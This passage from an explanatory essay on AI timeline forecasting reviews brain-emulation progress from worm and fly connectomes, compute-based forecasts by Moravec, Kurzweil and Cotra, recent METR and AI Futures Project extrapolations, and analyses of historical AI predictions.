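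| Worm *C. elegans*, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 | 15 years |
| Fruit fly larva, brain | 2023 | 3,016 | 12 years |
| Adult female fruit fly, brain | 2024 | 139,255 | 33 person-years of proofreading |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 cubic millimetre | 2025 | about 120,000 | proofreading unfinished |
| Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,691 | 10 years, with 44 person-years of proofreading |

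The map of the fruit fly larva's brain has 548,000 synapses, according to Live Science's *1st complete map of an insect's brain contains 3,016 neurons*. The adult female's has 54.5 million, about a hundred times as many, according to Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly’s brain*. The adult male's map, which Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*, also covers the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026) is the source for the figures on the work the male's map took. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. The mouse sample contains more synapses, about 523 million, but it is only 0.2% of a mouse's brain. By January 2025, people had checked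 only about 1,700 of its axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output.

Faster proofreading cut the human work of reconstructing one fly neuron from 11.2 hours in 2018 to 19 minutes by 2021. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take 27 billion hours, or about 14 million working years. Mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fly's, but the newest software makes far fewer errors, so the total should fall a long way. Images of a whole human brain would also fill at least two billion terabytes. Scanning has therefore remained well short of a whole mouse brain, though researchers are now working on pieces ten times the size of the 2025 sample.

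Computing power has been less of an obstacle. Researchers have already simulated networks of simplified neurons approaching the size of a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second and one or two terabytes of memory. A single top AI chip is fast enough but doesn't have enough memory, so the work has to be split between several chips, and the main difficulty becomes sending signals between them quickly enough.

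### Why the worm's wiring was not enough

The hardest task is translating a map of the brain into a model. Nobody has emulated the worm *C. elegans*, even though John White and his colleagues published a map of its neurons forty years ago, in 1986. They traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed photographs, combining parts of five worms. Their map has about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 direct electrical connections between neurons, and 2,000 connections to muscles.

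A wiring diagram leaves out too much. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, which fires if its total input reaches a threshold:

- if A and B each add 1 and the threshold is 1, C fires when either is active
- if the threshold is 2, C fires only when both are active
- if B subtracts 1 and the threshold is 1, C fires when A is active and B isn't

The diagram is the same in all three cases, so to choose between them, a modeller needs to know the strength of each synapse, whether it excites or inhibits, and how C responds to its input. Researchers have measured these electrical properties directly in only a few of the worm's cells, and they fill many of the gaps with values from other species.

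Some signals don't follow the wiring. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can carry messages between neurons that don't touch. When researchers stimulated single neurons and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs, the signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring map. Two worms of the same age can also differ in 40 to 50% of their connections.

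OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a simulated worm that can crawl. In its published version, the neurons drive the body but get no feedback from it, so the simulation can't find food by smell or learn from experience, as a real worm can. BAAIWorm, from 2024, added that feedback. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail and connects them to a body with 96 muscles, and it can zigzag towards food. Its builders chose synapse strengths that reproduced recorded brain activity, because nobody had measured the real ones.

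Another group ignored the biology and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that extending the predictions to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. The recordings are also incomplete, since no method has yet captured every pulse from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

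### What the fly models reproduce

Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and his colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 neurons from a map of an adult female's brain. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires at a threshold. The researchers used predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. They gave every synapse the same basic strength, which they adjusted until the simulated taste of sugar produced the right response in a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. The model then correctly predicted 91% of 164 experimental results.

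This is good evidence that wiring determines a lot of a fly's behaviour. But the tests mostly covered feeding and antenna cleaning, and researchers already understood the circuits for both well. The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and its connections never change, so it can't learn.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, connected a fly brain model to a simulated body that walks and grooms itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the simulated fly's behaviour is 91% accurate, but that appears to be the score of Shiu's model, which had no body. The simulated fly also can't form memories. After the male fly map came out in September, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault replied that "we have not uploaded flies". He explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*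 (2026) that the fly in one demonstration had trained on a single track of a rhythm game, couldn't play others, and made little use of what it saw.

Realistic walking is weak evidence that a brain has been copied faithfully. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and his colleagues connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body. They trained an artificial network to convert the worm's signals into leg movements, and the combined system walked very much like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the ability to walk must have come from the training.

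Comparing activity inside the model with activity inside the animal is a better test. In November 2026, researchers at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia presented a model that links the fly's nerve cord to 96 leg muscles and thousands of sensory bristles. When they set the model to turn left or right, the neurons that carry commands down from the brain behaved much as they do in living flies (许, 2026, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*). This is evidence about only one kind of movement, not about other fly behavior such as courtship, fighting or memory.

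### New dates for emulation

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 312 neuroscientists, fewer than a tenth of those invited. Respondents estimated when someone would have emulated various animals so well that the emulation's behaviour was indistinguishable from the original's, and they expected it to take a long time.

| Animal | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
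|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The survey's date for emulating a human brain is at least 75 years later than Sandberg and Bostrom's "before mid-century". The two dates aren't strictly comparable, because the roadmap's date depended on level 5 being enough, and the survey offered no answers between 2095 and 2125. The neuroscientists also doubted that structure alone would be enough. Their median estimate was a 40% chance that a perfectly preserved brain could ever yield an emulation with the original's memories, or 62% if researchers had also recorded that brain's activity during life.

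Extrapolating from the growth of brain maps gives a similar date. The largest complete map grew from 302 neurons in 1986 to 139,255 in 2024, doubling about every 4.3 years. At that rate, a complete human map would arrive in about 2107. This estimate rests on only two data points, and better software could shorten the wait considerably, but researchers would still have to translate the map into a working model.

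Both early schedules went wrong at the step of working out a neuron's behaviour from its picture. Sandberg and Bostrom could extrapolate the price of computing from decades of figures, but there was no such trend for this step. Markram tried to infer much of the missing data. A date also depends on how many people do the work, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

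These delays are weak evidence about how long other kinds of AI will take. A working emulation of a human brain would be a human-level AI, so human-level AI will arrive no later than the first such emulation. But designing an AI from scratch requires only a method that learns well, not the strength of every synapse in a particular animal. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had an advantage over AI because its goal was well defined, whereas nobody could measure how far AI was from success. Progress in emulation is easier to measure, but AI has advanced much faster, and it now does most of the kind of tracing that White's team did by hand.

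## Dates calculated from computing power

The price of computing has fallen for decades, and several forecasters have used that trend to calculate a date for human-level AI. The usual calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how many operations a second the brain performs.
2. Project the price of computing.
3. Find the year when that many operations a second become affordable.
4. Add time for people to develop the software.

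The third step depends on the buyer, since a government can afford a given machine long before a household can. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, lists the amount anyone is likely to pay as one of the things a forecaster has to know.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec made his first estimate in the 1970s. As he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he compared the brain's switching operations with those in computer circuits and put the brain's computing power at about a trillion (10¹²) operations a second. For twenty years, AI researchers had been using computers that did a million a second, so the estimate seemed "horribly pessimistic". In 1974 he charted the cost of transistors, which was falling a hundredfold every decade.

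In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec raised the figure to 10 trillion (10¹³). He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach it before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030, according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). The price of that much computing power would fall 10,000-fold in twenty years, which is again a hundredfold every decade.

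Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, based a new estimate on the retina, which detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 100,000 and got 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second for the whole brain. This assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina does. The best supercomputers of 1998 could run a few trillion instructions a second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he expected cheap machines to be powerful enough in the 2020s.

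Kurzweil instead based his estimate on the brain's connections. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He wrote that $2,000 of specialised chips could do about 2 billion a second in 1997, and expected this to double every year, reaching the brain's level after 23 doublings, in 2020. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he used 10¹⁶, kept 2020 as the date when a $1,000 computer would match the brain, and expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029.

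Moravec's 1988 estimate of the brain's computing speed and Kurzweil's 1999 estimate differ by a factor of 2,000. But if the price of computing falls a hundredfold every decade, a 2,000-fold error moves the date by only about 17 years. The method can therefore give a useful estimate of when sufficient hardware will be available, even when nobody knows the brain's speed precisely.

Moravec's hardware dates held up well. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer from 1,100 Apple desktops for about $5 million, and it did 10¹³ calculations a second. A $699 graphics card could do the same by 2017, thirteen years before his date for a personal computer. His 1998 estimate was also about right, since a $1,599 graphics card released in 2022 does roughly 8 × 10¹³ calculations a second. Kurzweil's hardware date was too early. In 2020, $1,000 bought about 3 × 10¹³ calculations a second, several hundred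 times less than his 1999 figure.

The allowances for software are harder to judge. Moravec's 2010 date was for the supercomputer, but AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists it as his prediction for AGI, which he later revised to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works at that project, looked through *Mind Children* in 2021 and thought Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by 2038, which would make 2040 only a slight revision.

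Kurzweil's date for the Turing test has done better than his hardware date. A language model passed a five-minute version in 2025, although he had a longer and harder test in mind. Developers were willing to spend millions, so they didn't need to wait for a $1,000 computer to match the brain. Kurzweil expected much of the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, but it mostly came from elsewhere.

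Both men calculated the computing power needed to run a mind. A neural network also has to learn, which takes far more computation. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. A machine doing Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second would have needed more than 6,000 years to do that training.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when someone could afford to train a human-level AI. She defined her target, transformative AI, as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy would then double every two and a half years instead of every 25, as she explained in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021).

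The writer Scott Alexander explains Cotra's method on his blog, Astral Codex Ten (2022). It starts by estimating that the brain does about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, because it has 10¹⁵ synapses that each carry about one signal a second. Cotra assumed that an artificial network would be a tenth as efficient, so it would need 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. It would have about 10¹⁵ weights, 10,000 times as many as GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020.

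The computing power needed to train a neural network depends on the "horizon", which is how long the network must wait to learn whether it did well. A gambler at a slot machine finds out in a second, while the founder of a company may wait ten years. Cotra didn't know which was closer to what human-level AI needs, so she made estimates for three horizons. She made three more based on biology.

| Anchor | FLOP needed for training | Weight |
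|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights leave 10% for the possibility that none of the six is right. The lifetime anchor is a brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP a second multiplied by the 10⁹ seconds it takes to grow up, about 30 years. Cotra then multiplied this by about 1,000, because she expected computers to learn less efficiently than brains. The genome anchor treats the genome as a model with 750 million adjustable values and a long horizon. The evolution anchor covers all the computing that animals' nervous systems have ever done:

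10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁰ animals × 10⁵ FLOP a second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

It treats every animal as a tiny worm, because worms are so numerous that the others hardly affect the total.

Cotra then turned these amounts into money. One dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so 10³³ would have cost $10¹⁶, or ten quadrillion dollars. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. If both take 2.5 years, each halves eight times by 2040:

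$10¹⁶ ÷ 2⁸ ÷ 2⁸ ≈ $150 billion

Ajeya Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, reaching about $180 billion in 2040. By this simplified calculation, someone could afford a training run of 10³³ FLOP in about 2040. Her full report gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Its median is later than 2040 partly because she put a quarter of the weight on estimates that training would take about 10³⁶ or 10⁴¹ FLOP.

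In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. She had lowered her threshold for what counts as transformative, thought short-horizon training was more likely to be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected.

### How the assumptions compare with what happened

The revised date soon looked too late as well. Alexander reviews the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, using John Crox's 2025 comparison with data from Epoch AI. Crox was checking Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, which added the effect of AI speeding up its own development.

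The comparison uses "effective compute", which Open Philanthropy defines as physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, because developers each year used 3.6 times as much computing power and made their algorithms three times as efficient. Over five years, that compounds to about 140,000-fold growth instead of 600-fold.

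Cotra's forecasts of spending and of the price of computing were close. Her large error was in algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She then chose a slower rate because researchers can make faster progress on a narrow, well-defined test. Even the study's rate would have been too slow, at only about 70% a year. Later studies found that algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet.

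Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed this out at the time and complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things". Marius Hobbhahn thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for uncertain rates of progress.

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. If effective compute had kept growing 3.6-fold a year, it would have reached 10³⁰ FLOP in about 2032 and 10³³ in about 2037. At 10.7-fold a year, it would reach 10³⁰ around the end of 2026 and 10³³ in about 2029 or 2030. When Crox put the new growth rates into Davidson's model, the model gave 2030 as the date for AGI. But the threefold figure for algorithms is uncertain.

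Alexander concludes that Cotra's model was nearly right apart from this one number. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much computing AGI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Neither view has had a proper test, because nobody has trained an AI that multiplies economic growth tenfold. Nobody knows whether 10³⁰, 10³³ or some other amount of computing is enough, and the corrected date of 2030 is still a forecast.

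GPT-4's training used 20 times the basic lifetime figure, and the model did not transform the economy, so 10²⁴ FLOP isn't enough with the methods of 2022. The training used only a fiftieth of the figure that includes Cotra's thousandfold allowance, so it doesn't rule that figure out.

A comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* raises a different doubt about using the brain as a guide. Cotra assumed that a network with ten times as many weights needs about six times as much training data, but the 2022 research behind Chinchilla found that it should get ten times as much. A brain would need a longer life to get more data, but a developer can get it more easily, so a network much smaller than a brain might reach human level by training on far more data.

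### Whether computing power can give a date

Yudkowsky had made a more general objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, that the brain's computing power is a poor guide to how much an AI needs, because that depends on what its designers know. Nobody in 1900 knew how to build an aeroplane, but by 1920 many people did, and a trend in engine prices wouldn't have shown when they would learn. Cotra's model allowed for gradual improvements in algorithms, but Yudkowsky expected unpredictable changes of method.

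He also thought Cotra's date was too late. He reasoned that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first. He rarely gave dates himself, though he once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he later accused forecasts like hers of misdirecting funding, and invited readers to correct him.

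The researcher Carl Shulman replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that computing power deserved the most attention because it had changed the most, growing by many powers of ten while human work on AI had grown by only a few. More computing power also helps researchers find better algorithms, since they can run more experiments.

Moravec had made a similar argument in 1998, claiming that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster computers. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked him whether this meant that firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest would speed up progress. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI researcher, similarly asked Shulman whether a chatbot like ELIZA could compete with GPT-3 if it ran on a big enough computer. It obviously couldn't, so more computing power is not a general substitute for better ideas.

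Mark Xu, another researcher, tried to reconcile the two positions. He suggested that every algorithm has a range in which extra computing power helps, and that new algorithms mostly extend that range. Paul Christiano offered evidence from chess. Modern algorithms would have cut the computing cost of winning the 1995 computer championship about fiftyfold, and modern hardware would have cut it more than a thousandfold. But algorithms matter more for matching the programs of 2015, because the old programs gain little from extra computing power.

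Shulman's position has fitted the years since 2020 better. AI has improved mostly through larger training runs and steady refinements, and language models still use the transformer, which was introduced in 2017. Yudkowsky was probably right that 2052 was too late, but so far this is because existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected, which is not the reason he emphasised. Yudkowsky's main objection still applies to the amount of computing needed, which nobody has derived from the brain.

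Byrnes thinks Cotra should have given the lifetime anchor more than 5% weight. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, he assumes for the sake of argument that someone will eventually discover the brain's learning algorithm, and that it is very different from those of today's networks. Cotra doubted the anchor mainly because it didn't fit the way existing networks learn, and because it implied that a company could already have trained a transformative AI with 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $10 million. Byrnes answers that a different algorithm needn't learn like existing networks, and that nobody can train an algorithm they haven't discovered.

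He also rejects the thousandfold allowance for inefficiency. The estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is already for simulating a brain on a computer, so adding the allowance counts the same inefficiency twice. He expects a computer to need less, because it could run the brain's algorithm without simulating neurons. For example, about 30 neurons wired in a loop can produce a steady rhythm, but a programmer could produce the same rhythm with a one-line formula.

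Under these assumptions, Byrnes gives at least a 25% chance that widely used systems would follow within ten years of the algorithm's discovery and that each would cost less than $10 million to train. He compares the wait after the discovery to the seven years between AlexNet and GPT-2, and thinks it could be shorter because the chips, money and trained staff already exist. This is a good argument that computing power might not delay a brain-like AI for long. But Byrnes counts from the discovery of the algorithm, so his argument can't be used to predict a date. The failure of much larger training runs to produce such an AI isn't evidence against his argument, because none of them used the algorithm he has in mind.

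### Extrapolating from what AI can already do

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, uses AI's test results instead of the brain to estimate the computing power needed. It started with time horizons, a measure from METR, which evaluates AI models. A model has a 50% time horizon of five hours if it succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

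The project's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to code. To get a date, a forecaster has to decide what time horizon such an AI would have. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Suppose that an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 167 times longer, or 7.4 doublings:

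- if the horizon doubles every four months, it gets there in mid-2028
- if it doubles every seven months, it gets there in mid-2030

The doubling time for horizons has shortened. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons were growing tenfold a year by early 2026, but predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, takes up a large share of spending on computing.

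The project's full model also allows for slower growth in computing power, AI speeding up its own development, and doublings that get faster as the horizon lengthens. It includes the last adjustment because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. The project runs many simulations of the model with different values for the uncertain quantities.

The model the project introduced in December 2025 gave dates for automating coding that were three to five years later than those from the model behind *AI 2027*. Most of the change came from revised assumptions about how much AI would speed up research, not from new test results. During 2026 the dates moved earlier. The table shows the median dates that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland gave for the Automated Coder.

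| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, though no measurement determined the new figure.

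By then METR's tasks were becoming too easy for the best models. Cotra notes that the range for Opus 4.6's horizon was 5.3 to 66 hours. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a way of setting dates. Nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did. People also disagreed about how much the doublings would speed up.

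They therefore added two other methods. The first, which they prefer, extrapolates coding "uplift", or how many times faster programmers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the calculation uses the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the excess was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the date is May 2028.

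The starting uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.2 gives a date of May 2029, and 4 gives September 2027.

The second new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The forecasters relate revenue to a general index of AI ability, then guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. The method uses real sales figures, but revenue depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers, as well as on AI ability.

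Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The project's estimate that progress was running at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027* also pointed to mid-2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the uncertain numbers for every method himself. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own values. In 2022 Alexander had a similar worry about Cotra's report, in which four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, the date most other forecasters favoured then.

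Critics also often say the model is too complex. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 adjustable quantities instead of 33. Its median date for AI doing more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. It still predicts enormous progress by 2035, so the expectation of rapid change doesn't depend on the more detailed model, although the exact year does.

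### The November revision

The predicted dates moved again in November 2026, after METR had spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that study, calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

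Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times faster than it otherwise would. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4%. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace a company's entire human research staff, in 2027. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also see a 35 to 65% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

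This is a large change to base mainly on one report about one company. Depending on how METR analysed the tests, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and it fell to 1.4 when the comparison included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the estimate.

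The extrapolations give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. The earliest date comes from using only the old model's simulations that match the reported speed-up. But such a speed-up was very unlikely under that model, and Lifland and colleagues have not yet worked out why the model was wrong, so there is little reason to trust those few simulations' later predictions.

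## Collections of published predictions

Researchers have collected and counted as many published predictions as they could find, because a few famous quotations can't show what forecasters in general believed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the best-known collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched writings from 1950 to 2012 and found 257 predictions about AI. Many gave no date, and some only argued that a computer could never think. That left a small sample of 95 that implied a date for human-level AI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count by AI Impacts of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018.

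### From statements to dates

To compare the 95 predictions, Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reduced each to a single year. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, read the statements and followed these rules:

- if the forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, use that year
- if the forecaster gave a range, use its midpoint
- if the entry covers a group of experts, use the middle expert's date
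- if the date is for a partial or superintelligent AI, use it unchanged

These rules can produce dates that nobody proposed. McCarthy said in 1977 that AI would take five to 500 years, and the midpoint of that range is the year 2229. Armstrong also had to decide whether "within thirty years" was a range or a deadline. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that people who expect AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but the midpoint rule can date their predictions fifty years apart.

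AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year in which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not. This rule has a weakness too, because it turns "AI will obviously exist before 3000" into a prediction of 3000. AI Impacts also removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added a few predictions that Wang and Potter had missed, which left 65. The median date was 2030 by Armstrong's rule, both before and after these changes, and 2037 by AI Impacts' rule. The median is therefore fairly stable, even though the date for a single entry may depend heavily on who interpreted it.

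### A misread column

The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, which means at least one of the two predictions had to be wrong by 25 years or more. Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly, because people learn to make good judgments when they soon find out whether they were right, and forecasters of human-level AI don't get that feedback. Their results seemed to confirm this. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 named a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they attributed to other people. The two groups looked so similar that Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that expertise helped.

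Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this comparison to a misread spreadsheet. The published data had no column for expertise, but one column recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, using eight labels such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority", and Sotala agreed that he and Armstrong must have taken that label to mean "expert".

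The label "expert" meant that the prediction relied on an expert's intuition, whether the forecaster's own or somebody else's. An AI researcher who gave detailed reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, as Marcus Hutter did, while a journalist who quoted researchers could count as an expert, as did Brad Darrach, who wrote the Life article about Shakey. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec were in both groups, so some of the similarity between the groups came from comparing people with themselves.

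Without that comparison, the paper has no evidence about whether experts predict better than other people. The findings of wide disagreement and clustered dates don't depend on the column, so they still hold. Armstrong then counted the predictions again, using four groups that AI Impacts had defined by occupation. The last two columns of the table come from this recount, which used more predictions than the medians did.

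| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median date | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

Researchers who worked directly on general intelligence expected human-level AI 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did, and people outside these fields expected it much later still. Some groups had only six people, so the exact figures are unreliable. The groups are not interchangeable, contrary to what the 2012 paper had suggested, but the differences don't show which group knew more.

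### Predicting AI just before one's own death

According to a popular theory, people predict that a wonderful technology will arrive just in time to save them. Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, named it the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that Maes listed people who had publicly predicted that humans would be able to upload their minds to computers, and compared the predicted dates with the years in which those people would turn seventy. The dates reportedly matched for everyone on the list, but Kelly heard this from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and nobody kept the data.

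The MIRI collection gives the theory little support. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) were within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, about 17% would have been that close.

Sotala also made a simpler count, which appears in the comments on Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions are we getting better* (2012). In this count, 31 predictions put human-level AI within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 put it later, assuming everyone lives to 80.

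Age provides another test. If all forecasters expected AI to arrive when they were 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 60-year-old a wait of 20, so age and predicted wait would have a strong negative correlation. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, which is practically zero, so wishful thinking about death doesn't explain the dates in this collection. The theory may still be true of predictions about mind uploading, which could save a forecaster's life more directly than human-level AI could.

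### Always twenty years away

Twenty years is a common forecast for human-level AI, which an old joke says is always that far away, but most forecasters gave a different figure. Armstrong's first analysis gave the joke some support, since over a third of the predictions named a date 15 to 25 years ahead. In his recount after the correction, 36% were 10 to 25 years ahead, but that window spans 15 years instead of 10, so the predictions are less tightly clustered than they first appeared. The median wait in AI Impacts' version is 30 years.

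The joke also implies that the predicted wait doesn't change over time. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares predictions from before and after 2000. The share of predictors who expected AI within any given number of years differed between the two groups by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. This is weak evidence of a constant wait, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another.

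All six predictions made before 1980 gave waits shorter than the 30-year median, which would happen by chance only once in 64 times (½⁶). The founders' published dates probably weren't typical even then, since computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were no more hopeful than researchers in recent surveys. Armstrong also found no predictions in the collection from before the 1990s that gave a wait longer than fifty years. He suggested that sceptics of that period tended to call AI impossible, which gave him no date to plot. Later sceptics were more likely to say "in a century or two".

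Armstrong and Sotala also compared the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed with the whole collection. The two sets looked alike, so they suspected that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes. AI Impacts objects that failed predictions are an unrepresentative sample. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted a wait of ten years, another twenty and another thirty. If human-level AI doesn't exist at the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed:

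- three with a wait of ten years
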